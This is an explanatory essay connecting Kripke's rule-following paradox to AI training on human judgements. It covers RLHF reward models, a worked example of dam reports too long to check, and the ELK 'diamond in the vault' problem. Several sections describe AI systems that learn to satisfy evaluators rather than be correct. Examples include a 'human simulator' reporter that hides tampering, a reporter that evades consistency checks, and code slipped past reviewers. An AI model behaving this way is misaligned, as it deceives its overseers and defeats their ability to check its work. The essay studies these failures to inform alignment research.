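# Extending human approval to AI outputs no one can check: the rule-following problem

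## What does it mean to extend human approval to outputs no one can check?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. In much of the practical work, people judge whether a system's outputs are good, and developers train the system to produce more of what people approved. This works where people can tell a good output from a bad one. But AI systems also produce outputs that no reviewer can judge with confidence, such as documents of several thousand pages or analyses that require more expertise than any one person has. Human approval then has to extend from the outputs people can judge to those they can't, and it can do so in many conflicting ways. The rule-following problem, which the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, asks what, if anything, makes one way of continuing a finite record of cases the correct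 way. Here the record consists of human judgements of AI outputs.

### From ratings to a score for every output

The best-known technique for training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model, a system that produces text, until it can follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a worker two responses to the same request and recording which one the worker picks. They use these choices to train another model, the reward model, to give a response to a request a numerical score. Third, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

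The numbers have a precise meaning. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, the most common kind of reward model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices the workers actually made. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, and infinitely many sets of scores fit the same choices. This is harmless because the shifted scores rank all responses in the same order. But reward models can also fit the workers' choices equally well and rank other responses differently, which is a problem.

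*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a reward model assigns a value to any combination of tokens (the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text), whether or not the result makes sense to people. A trained reward model therefore scores even documents that no worker could have assessed. Those scores are a by-product of fitting a function to other cases, and no one chose them.

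RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human rater with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that many other tasks, such as open-ended questions and long interactions with software, allow no such check. Developers use reward models and language models acting as judges for these tasks, but the scores are still only proxies for what the developers want. Human raters are also still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe checking the facts in AI outputs as a task that people already find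 hard.

### Approval as evidence and approval as definition

When an engineer approves a calculation, the approval is evidence that the calculation is right, but doesn't make it right. Some alignment proposals instead define a good output as one the evaluator would approve.

Some of these proposals concern "approval-directed" systems, which take whatever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an article on a site that explains mathematics and AI, argues that this requires less of the overseer than it may seem to. Suppose an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the choice well enough by working out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the evidence the system has and the time it has to think, even without knowing where the diamond is. This is still demanding when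 the system knows much more than the overseer.

Other definitions use the judgment of a hypothetical, better evaluator. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes defining alignment by the answer people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help avoiding their biases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly says that human feedback on a system more capable than its raters should be as good as if the rater understood all the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

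The difference between treating approval as evidence of correctness and treating it as the definition matters most where the evaluator cannot judge. If approval is only evidence, a report too long to check is still correct or incorrect, whatever anyone would think of it. If approval is the definition, there is no separate standard, so whether the report is correct depends entirely on the conditions under which we imagine the evaluator judging it. An evaluator with an afternoon might disagree with an evaluator with a thousand years about the same report.

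### The problem stated exactly

The *evaluator* is the person or group whose approval is at stake, and a *verdict* is the evaluator's judgement for or against one output. (RLHF workers mostly compare two outputs instead, but yes-or-no verdicts are simpler and raise the same problem.) An output is *checkable* if the evaluator can judge it reliably with the time, knowledge and tools at hand, and *uncheckable* otherwise.

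Let X be the set of all outputs and C the set of checkable ones. The evaluator's verdicts are a function v that assigns "approve" or "reject" to each member of C. An *extension of approval* is any function f that assigns one of these verdicts to every member of X and agrees with v on C. The definition does not constrain f outside C, so n uncheckable outputs allow 2^n extensions. If X has ten members and seven are checkable, there are 2^3 = 8 extensions. Making one more output checkable halves the number to four, and a single extension remains only when all ten are checkable. Realistic cases are far from full checkability, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens.

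C includes checkable outputs that no one has rated yet, because the developers can get ratings for them by asking. They can also get ratings for uncheckable outputs, but they can't rely on them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. They didn't know that they were judging outputs outside C. The definition requires an extension to match human verdicts only on C so that it can disagree with verdicts like these.

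Outputs fall outside C for different reasons. The evaluator may see too little, as with the robot hand, or may see everything but lack the competence to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Checking may also take too long. The Google DeepMind paper gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Better tools can enlarge C, but an aid that makes the evaluator more confident without making the verdicts more reliable does not. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed them its explanation, confidence and label, while search results and evidence alone led to more appropriate trust.

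### Ten reports about a dam

Suppose an AI system writes technical reports on whether old dams can safely hold more water, and an engineer evaluates them. Ten reports lie on her desk. Seven are short, and she can redo every calculation in them. Three run to thousands of pages, and she can read them but not check them. To keep the example clean, let length be the only thing that ever puts a report beyond her. Here are three rules she might be taken to be applying:

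- the *correctness rule*: approve a report if it is correct;
- the *satisfaction rule*: approve a report if the evaluator would be satisfied after reading it;
- the *short-and-correct rule*: approve a report if it is correct and short enough to check.

The rules must agree on the seven short reports. All seven are short enough to check, and the engineer finds every error in them, so the reports that satisfy her are exactly the correct ones. Now suppose report 8 is correct and convincing, report 9 is correct but its conclusions are so strange that she would not accept it, and report 10 is wrong in a way she would never notice.

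| Rule | Report 8: correct, convincing | Report 9: correct, unconvincing | Report 10: wrong, convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | approve | approve | reject |
| Satisfaction | approve | reject | approve |
| Short-and-correct | reject | reject | reject |

These are three of the eight extensions. Two of the other five also have natural descriptions. One approves all three long reports, and the other approves only report 8, the long report that is both correct and convincing. The remaining three need contrived descriptions (one approves a long report only if it is wrong and convincing), but they are also consistent with the seven verdicts.

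A system that follows the satisfaction rule has reason to produce reports like the tenth. It resembles what alignment researchers call a human simulator, which answers by predicting what a human would believe after seeing the same evidence. A system that follows the short-and-correct rule is safer but much less useful, because it leaves unsolved every problem whose solution takes thousands of pages.

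### Which rule was learned, which rule the data reveal, and which rule is right

The engineer's reports raise three questions that are easily confused. One is which rule a given system has learned. This is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by giving the system long reports with planted errors or by studying its internal workings. The Google DeepMind paper describes an imagined system whose reward depends on how many of its changes to a program the developers put into use. The goals of writing good code and getting code into use both fit this training, but they lead to different behavior once the system can get bad code past its reviewers.

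The data may not reveal the intended rule even to a perfect learner. Lang and Forré study this problem mathematically. They represent the evaluator's values as a list of weights, one for each feature of the AI's behaviour that the evaluator cares about, and they treat feedback as the weighted sum of the features the evaluator *believes* are present. Suppose the two features in the dam example are "correct" and "satisfying". A report satisfies the engineer exactly when she believes it is correct, so she always believes that both features are present or that both are absent, and her feedback reveals only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0, of 0 and 1, or of ½ and ½ produce identical feedback on every report she could ever rate, so no amount of this feedback would distinguish them. Yet they give report 10 a score of 0, 1 and ½ respectively. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears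 if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the observations, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. The engineer's beliefs don't vary enough, because a report can be both wrong and satisfying, but she can never believe that a report is both.

This analysis assumes that the engineer has a definite set of weights to recover. Whether she does is the philosophical question of whether any fact makes one of the rules the intended one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* answers yes as a matter of belief, holding that "the right answer exists as a meaningful concept" even where people cannot supply it. But the paper defines that answer in terms of unlimited knowledge and reflection, and says it is unclear whether this definition is well defined for actual human beings.

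Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* and draw the same distinction between the machine and its target. They observe that older disputes about neural networks and grammar were over whether networks represent the right rules, which linguistics supplied. Kripke's argument concerns what determines the target rule in the first place. Their own experiments show how easy it is to confuse the two questions. They tested models on additions with more digits than any in the training data and found that accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence about what the models had learned, but it has no bearing on what makes addition the right target, because marking the models' answers wrong already assumes that addition was the target.

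The choice between rules is *underdetermined* when the evidence fits several of them, whether or not one of them is correct. It is *indeterminate* when there is no fact about which of them is correct. Arbital's diamond example is underdetermined but not indeterminate, since the AI system's evidence may fit both boxes equally well, but the diamond is in one of them. The same could be true of the engineer's rule, because she may have cared about correctness all along and never had occasion to show it. Or she may never have thought, wanted or decided anything that bears on reports no one can check, in which case no discovery about her would reveal which rule was hers.

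All eight functions fit the engineer's seven verdicts, so the verdicts alone underdetermine how her approval extends to other reports. Something else about her, her situation or the rules themselves might still favour one of the eight. Her approval is indeterminate only if nothing does, which is a much stronger claim. Indeterminacy can also be partial. Facts about the engineer might exclude every rule that approves report 10 but leave open whether she is committed to approving long reports that are correct.

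The difference affects what a developer can sensibly do. If the evidence underdetermines which rule the engineer intended, the developer can look for better evidence, or assign probabilities to the candidate rules and hedge between them. If her intention is indeterminate, there is no fact about which rule she intended, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to its being the correctness rule. Whoever trains the system on long reports is then choosing a rule for her, even if the procedure looks like finding out what she wanted.

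## Why do past verdicts not single out one rule?

The best-known argument that nothing favours one rule over its rivals comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and did not endorse it. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recounts that commentators almost unanimously rejected it as a reading of Wittgenstein, but many philosophers came to think it posed a serious problem whether or not it was his. The argument is about the meanings of words, and it is easiest to follow in that form before it is applied to approval.

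### Plus and quus

Imagine that every sum you have ever done used numbers below 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. An imaginary sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a function called *quus*. If ⊕ stands for quus, then

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Every answer you have given so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. The numbers 57 and 5 are only examples. You do only finitely many sums in a lifetime, so there are always numbers you never add, and other wrong answers would work as well as 5. Infinitely many functions therefore agree with your record.

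The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which is true whatever anyone means by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical sense of "correct" from a metalinguistic sense, in which 125 is correct only if you mean addition by "plus". The sceptic doubts that 125 is correct in the metalinguistic sense.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if so, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. You may cite anything, including your behaviour, your brain and your feelings. The sceptic also grants you perfect memory of everything you have done and thought, and full access to your own mind. Scepticism about knowledge usually concerns truths that exist but that we may be unable to discover. Here, if someone with access to everything relevant still can't find what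 made "plus" mean addition, the natural conclusion is that nothing did.

In the collection that Verheggen introduces, Hannah Ginsborg reads the argument differently. She holds that it is about whether you can know that 125 conforms to your earlier uses of "plus", and that you can know this without knowing what you meant. Alexander Miller defends the usual reading, on which the questions about knowledge are a dramatic device for arguing that there is no fact about what you meant.

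The sceptic at first questions only what you meant in the past, because the two of you need words with settled meanings in order to argue. But if no fact made "plus" mean addition yesterday, none does today. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Kripke's other example is *tabair*, which applies to any table that isn't at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. If you have never thought about furniture at the Eiffel Tower, your past uses of "table" fit both meanings. The sceptic concludes that "there can be no such thing as meaning anything by any word".

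### What an answer would have to do

Kripke sets two conditions on an answer. It must cite a fact that "constitutes my meaning plus, not quus", and it must show "how I am justified in giving the answer '125'". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls these the *extensionality condition* and the *normativity condition*.

The extensionality condition requires a fact to settle the correct answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs you will never consider. A fact that settled only sums of numbers below a million would also fit a function that differs from addition at a million. The normativity condition requires a fact to explain why you ought to say 125. A brain scan showing that you are about to say 125 would predict your answer but not justify it, since a scan could equally well predict a mistake.

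Most philosophers accept the extensionality condition, but the normativity condition is disputed. Some hold that meanings impose obligations on speakers. Others reply that a meaning only determines which uses are correct, and that whether anyone ought to speak correctly is a separate question. The normativity condition is easier to defend for approval, because a standard of approval is meant to guide what a system ought to produce.

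Kripke considers about ten kinds of fact and rejects them all:

- *Past behaviour.* Every sum you have done fits quus too.
- *Instructions you gave yourself.* The words in the instructions are open to deviant readings of their own.
- *Mathematical laws that hold only of addition.* The symbols in the laws are open to deviant readings as well.
- *A mental image.* You could apply the same image to new cases in different ways.
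- *Dispositions to answer in certain ways.* They are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they concern what you would say, not what you should say.
- *A machine that embodies the function.* Real machines are finite and break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended.
- *An abstract meaning that picks out addition.* Something must still make this the meaning that you have in mind.
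- *The simplicity of the addition hypothesis.* Simplicity may help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but it doesn't tell us what the fact is.
- *A distinctive feeling of meaning addition.* A feeling doesn't tell you how to answer a new sum.
- *A primitive state of meaning addition, which consists in nothing else.* Kripke grants that this answer may be irrefutable but finds it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums.

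The sceptic's argument against the primitive state is weaker than most of the others, because a state can be mysterious and still exist. Critics often object that the sceptic assumes any fact about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind.

### The regress of interpretations

You learned a method for addition as well as examples, but this doesn't rule out quus, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words that describe the method. In Kripke's example, you add x and y by counting out x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. If "count" means count, this method gives the sum. But you have counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic suggests that by "count" you always meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it came from joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which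 case the answer is 5. The marble method then gives 5 for 68 and 57, as quus requires.

You could explain "count" with another rule, but the words in that rule would need explaining too. Either the explanations never end, or they end in a rule that somehow allows only one reading, and the sceptic will ask why it does. Telling yourself to go on in the same way doesn't help either. Dorst (2014) points out in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that both addition and quaddition satisfy that instruction, because both agree with all the earlier examples.

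The engineer who evaluates dam reports would run into the same trouble if she told an AI system to "apply the same standard as before". A system that follows either the satisfaction rule or the correctness rule applies the same standard to long reports as to short ones. She might instead say "approve a report only if its calculations check out". But on a long report, calculations that are right and calculations that would satisfy her can differ, and "check out" could mean either. She could add that she means right, whether or not anyone can tell. Most people would take that to settle the matter, and only a sceptic of Kripke's kind would ask what she meant by "right".

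The philosophers G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker think the regress rests on a misunderstanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they read Wittgenstein as saying that understanding a rule is a practical ability, and that someone who understands "count" doesn't need a further rule to interpret it. This is plausible for counting, which people can do, but it helps less with the engineer's long reports. Her ability to evaluate a report is her ability to redo its calculations, and she can't redo the ones in the long reports.

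### How the problem differs from Hume's and Goodman's

David Hume asked what justifies us in drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Kripke compares this problem with the one his sceptic raises, since Hume and the sceptic both question a link between past and future. Hume questions the link between past and future events, while the sceptic questions the link between what you meant and what you now do. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke calls the sceptic's problem the most original in the history of scepticism while likening it to problems in Hume, Nelson Goodman and others.

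Still, Hume's problem and Kripke's are different. With a complete record of the future, we could answer Hume's question about what will happen, but not Kripke's question about which rule you are following. Even a record of every sum you will ever do is finite, and it doesn't show which of your answers are mistakes.

Goodman's problem is closer to this one. Call something *grue* at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2100, or if it is blue and the time is 2100 or later. Every emerald observed so far was green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit both "all emeralds are always green" and "all emeralds are always grue", which disagree about the colour of emeralds from 2100 onwards. Goodman argued that "grue" is not defective just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He defined *bleen*,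 which applies to blue things before 2100 and to green things from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue before 2100 and bleen from then on".

Goodman's question about prediction is which regularities to project into the future. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of ‘Grue’*, quotes Kripke's account of how "grue" can also raise a question about meaning. Perhaps by "green" you have always meant grue, in which case from 2100 you should apply the word to the sky and not to the grass. The extensionality condition connects the two problems, because it requires that whatever makes "green" mean green must pick out the green things and not the grue ones.

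Dorst argues that Goodman's reasoning leads to a predicament very much like Kripke's. Goodman's answer was to project the predicates that people have used most in past predictions, judging each by the class of things it picks out and not by the word itself. To apply this test, we have to know that past speakers used "green" to pick out green things and not grue things.

Suppose we want to predict the engineer's verdict on report 10, the long report that is wrong in a way she would never notice. We can give it to her and watch her approve it. That answers the question about prediction, but not whether she applied her standard correctly or made a mistake.

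### The argument applied to approval

The steps of Kripke's argument carry over to the engineer as follows.

| Step | Addition | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Finite record | All past sums used numbers below 57 | All reliable verdicts are on short reports |
| Rival rule | Quus agrees with addition below 57 | The satisfaction rule agrees with the correctness rule on short reports |
| New case | 68 + 57: 125 or 5? | Report 10: reject or approve? |
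| Concession | You have perfect memory and full access to your mind | The engineer recalls every verdict and every thought behind it |
| Extensionality | The fact must settle every sum | The fact must settle the verdict on every report |
| Normativity | The fact must show why you ought to say 125 | The fact must show why one ought to reject report 10 |
| Sceptical conclusion | No fact makes "plus" mean addition | No fact makes the correctness rule her standard |

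The sceptical conclusion follows from the earlier steps only if every candidate fact also fails, and Kripke's reasons for rejecting a candidate in the case of "plus" may not apply to approval. For example, an instruction might work better against the satisfaction rule than against quus, because the engineer can describe the satisfaction rule in ordinary words and rule it out.

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's sceptical argument to language models, with the training data in place of the past sums. A developer who trains a system on the engineer's verdicts is in a worse position than someone answering Kripke's sceptic. The sceptic lets that person cite any fact about the engineer's mind as well as her verdicts, but a system that learns only from her verdicts has no direct access to facts about her mind.

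### Where approval is unlike addition

The sum 68 + 57 is new to you only because the numbers are larger than any you have added. You can work it out with the method you already have, and much larger numbers would take only more paper and time. Similarly, the engineer can't check the long reports only because they are long. For many other outputs, more time alone would not be enough. The evaluators of the simulated robot hand had a clear standard but lacked a fact they needed to apply it. In other cases the evaluator lacks a concept. Suppose an AI system recommends a design based on a kind of structural risk that no engineer has ever thought about. Even an engineer with every measurement might have no standard for how much of that risk to accept.

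People are also far more confident about sums than about such outputs. Nearly everyone is more certain that 125 is the right answer than of any step in the sceptic's argument, so they can reasonably conclude that the argument contains a mistake. A developer can't always argue this way about an output, because people may have no confident verdict on it, or their confident verdict may be mistaken, as the engineer's approval of report 10 would be.

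The rival rules also differ from quus, which nobody uses and which breaks at an arbitrary point, 57. The satisfaction rule applies the same test to reports of every length, and it describes what the engineer would actually do. The short-and-correct rule treats long reports differently, but for a good reason, because a careful engineer might refuse to sign off on a dam report that no one can check. A developer who dismissed these rules as philosophical inventions would be ignoring plausible accounts of what the engineer wants.

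Addition is a definite function whatever anyone means by "plus", and there is a definite fact about whether a dam can hold more water. But for some outputs, such as a plan that trades flood protection against damage to farmland, it is less clear that there is a right answer independent of the evaluator's approval. If approval is what defines a good plan, then which plans are good depends on which rule the evaluator's approval follows, so the choice of rule is more than a question about words.

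### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that the argument would undermine every instruction. A dam keeper told to open the gate when the water reaches the red line has followed that instruction on only finitely many days. Kripke's sceptic could say that "open" meant open until today and close from today on. Nobody concludes that we should stop giving dam keepers instructions. If the sceptic's argument has no bearing on dam keepers, it is unclear why it should worry anyone who trains AI systems.

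The conclusion also seems to refute itself. Jones (2011), in *Semantic Scepticism*, describes the paradox that if the conclusion is true, it is meaningless and so cannot be true. Baker and Hacker call the conclusion "conceptual nihilism" and hold that the argument is certainly wrong, even if it is worth finding out why. Kripke doesn't defend the conclusion either, calling it "insane and intolerable".

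This objection works against the claim that no one means anything. But George Wilson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, distinguishes that radical claim from a more modest one, that no facts of the kind the sceptic demands constitute a speaker's meaning. The modest claim doesn't refute itself unless meaning requires such facts, and in the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke denies that it does. So the objection shows that the sceptic makes a mistake somewhere in reaching the radical claim, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

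The objection does show that the sceptic's argument gives no special reason to doubt instructions about uncheckable outputs, because the argument applies equally to every word. Anyone who thinks those outputs raise a special problem needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to an instruction to open a gate.

### The problem that remains without the general sceptic

Suppose the general sceptic is wrong, so that "plus" means plus, and "correct" and "satisfied" have their ordinary meanings. Each of the engineer's possible rules is then definite. It can still be unclear which of them, if any, is hers, because a person can mean something definite by a word without being committed to one way of extending it to new cases.

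Addition is an example. A child who has learned to add means addition by "plus", which settles every sum of ordinary whole numbers but not what "plus" means for infinite numbers. The mathematician Georg Cantor described two ways to extend addition to them. One treats numbers as sizes, and adding one thing to an infinite collection leaves its size unchanged. The other treats numbers as orderings. Let ω be the ordering of an endless queue with a first person, a second, a third and so on. If a newcomer joins at the front, the queue has the same form as before, so 1 + ω = ω. If the newcomer stands behind everyone, the queue now has a last person, so ω + 1 is different from ω.

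Both kinds of addition agree with the child's on all finite numbers, and neither was invented to make a philosophical point. Nothing in the child's understanding of school arithmetic determines which one the child meant. Mathematicians didn't have to settle this, because they could keep both under different names. A developer does have to choose, because a system that writes a long report must be trained to produce one report rather than another.

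The narrower problem is more serious for some outputs than for others. If we set aside the general doubts of Kripke's sceptic, who would reject any answer that relies on the meaning of "correct", the engineer can say "I meant correct, whether or not I could tell". If that is true, it rules out the satisfaction rule and the short-and-correct rule. But if she never distinguished correctness from what convinces her, she may be adopting a standard when she says this rather than reporting one she already had. And when the output is a report on whether a newly discovered risk to a river outweighs the benefit of storing more water, even a sincere commitment to correct calculations would not tell her how much weight to give each.

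## Which extension do AI systems trained on human judgements learn?

A system trained on the engineer's verdicts will respond to long reports in some way, whatever those verdicts commit her to, so it will have learned some extension of her approval, or something close to one. The best-known account of how a system could learn the wrong extension is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center. "Latent knowledge" is information that a trained system uses to make its predictions but doesn't report.

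### The diamond in the vault

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It can operate the machinery in sequences too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the vault camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated videos.

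The video shows a diamond on its pedestal both when the diamond is safe and when a robber has taken it and put a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. A search for plans that produce good-looking videos may therefore select either outcome. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that faked the view from all of them.

But the predictor must have computed something about the screen, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second output, the *reporter*, which can use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

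The reporter needs training too, and people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. The obvious method is to let a weaker AI operate the vault, so that people can check what happened in every scene, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. It is reasonable to hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things no one can follow, because the predictor already represents the situation internally, and putting that representation into words may be the most natural way to answer.

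### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how the method could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Someone who observes a few of the variables can use the net to work out probabilities for the rest. The two nets use different variables. The people's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's may have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

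Two very different reporters could come out of the training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

When the robber's screen is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. They correspond, respectively, to the correctness rule and the satisfaction rule in the dam example.

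Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its answers match the labels people gave. A common choice is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions, all correctly, and each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it favours. People believe the truth in these scenes, so both reporters favour the labelled answer every time. Both have a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.010, so reducing the loss does not select one reporter over the other.

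Now suppose that people were fooled in ten of the 1,000 scenes and labelled them wrongly. The human simulator predicts the mistakes, so its loss remains 0.010. The direct translator gives the labelled answer a probability of only 1% in those ten scenes, and its loss rises to

(990 × 0.010 + 10 × 4.605) / 1,000 ≈ 0.056.

Ten mistakes in a thousand are enough to make the honest reporter look more than five times worse. (A random slip, such as pressing the wrong key, would hurt both reporters equally, because nothing in the scene would allow a simulator to predict it.)

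When the human simulator has the same loss as another reporter, which one training would produce depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They count the method as a failure anyway, because they want one that works in the worst case. In their research, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would go wrong. That situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, so a long list of counterexamples is weak evidence about what real systems will do.

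### Repairs and their counterexamples

One fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and a viewer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the viewer would get this label wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

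The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter gets every such label right but still fails when the AI exploits a physical effect in memory chips that no human knows about. AI assistants could teach the operator new science, but the same problem would arise wherever the predictor had learned something the assisted operator had not.

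Other repairs leave the data alone and penalise features that a human simulator ought to have, such as complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But this penalty can fail when the predictor is very large, because the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, defining "the number of people in the room" in those terms could take more space than describing how people think. Whether simplicity could make a rule correct, rather than lead a learner to adopt it, is a separate question.

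A penalty on computation time does somewhat better. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can reuse the result, while a simulator must compute a person's reasoning from scratch. But if the training questions require only easy reasoning, simulating it takes a fixed amount of computation, and looking things up in an enormous predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of hard questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

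People could also check the reporter's answers against one another. If two break-ins were nearly identical but only one left a visible trace, a human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. But a reporter could defeat these checks by giving whatever answers would pass every check people can apply, true or not. Christiano and colleagues suspect such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, though they call this argument far from watertight.

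The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* list 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published, but it did not have to solve the problem.

One family of proposals, which earned only honourable mentions, would reward a reporter for being sensitive to what is really happening. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while a direct translator's answer depends on whether the diamond is there. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers as the reward requires without telling the truth, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

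A prize-winning proposal used continuity, penalising sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports the theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe, whereas the honest answer hardly changes. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so a direct translator for such a predictor would also change its answers suddenly.

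This resembles the regress of interpretations, but Kripke's sceptic has to reinterpret the words of an instruction, whereas a dishonest reporter satisfies the training objective exactly as written. The objective can include only what training can measure, and training can't measure whether a reporter answers truthfully about undetectable tampering.

None of this rules out a solution. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

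### Questions with clear answers

Like Arbital's two boxes, the vault is a case of underdetermination, not indeterminacy, and everyone agrees that they want the direct translator as the reporter. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only such cases. They count a counterexample only if the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and they explicitly set aside "the complexity or incoherence of human values".

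Christiano and colleagues discuss some borderline cases. In one, people believe that a bad vapour called miasma causes the flu, while an AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues think it should say yes if the guests had the flu, because something real lies behind the pattern that people attribute to miasma. It should say no if someone had poisoned the guests. But they would not count a wrong answer here as a failure, and they regard deciding which answer is desired as a philosophical problem.

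They also argue that clear questions may be enough for safety, because an AI that people could trust to tell them whether they were really safe could give them time to settle harder questions themselves. That may be right, but they therefore assume that a correct extension exists and ask how to get a machine to learn it. A plan that trades flood protection against farmland raises no obvious counterpart to the question of whether the diamond is there.

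### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Experimenters can't directly test what a system has learned about questions no one can answer, because they have nothing to compare its answers with. Instead, they test it on hard questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training data.

Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the fallible human to label training data for a larger model. The larger model often became more accurate than the small one, though less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions in the same field as models trained on hard ones. Other studies from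 the same period had conflicting results.

Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the confusion came from relying on human judgements of difficulty. They took six sets of test questions and estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models. They sorted each set into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew. When the gap was wide, models sometimes did worse than they had with no extra training.

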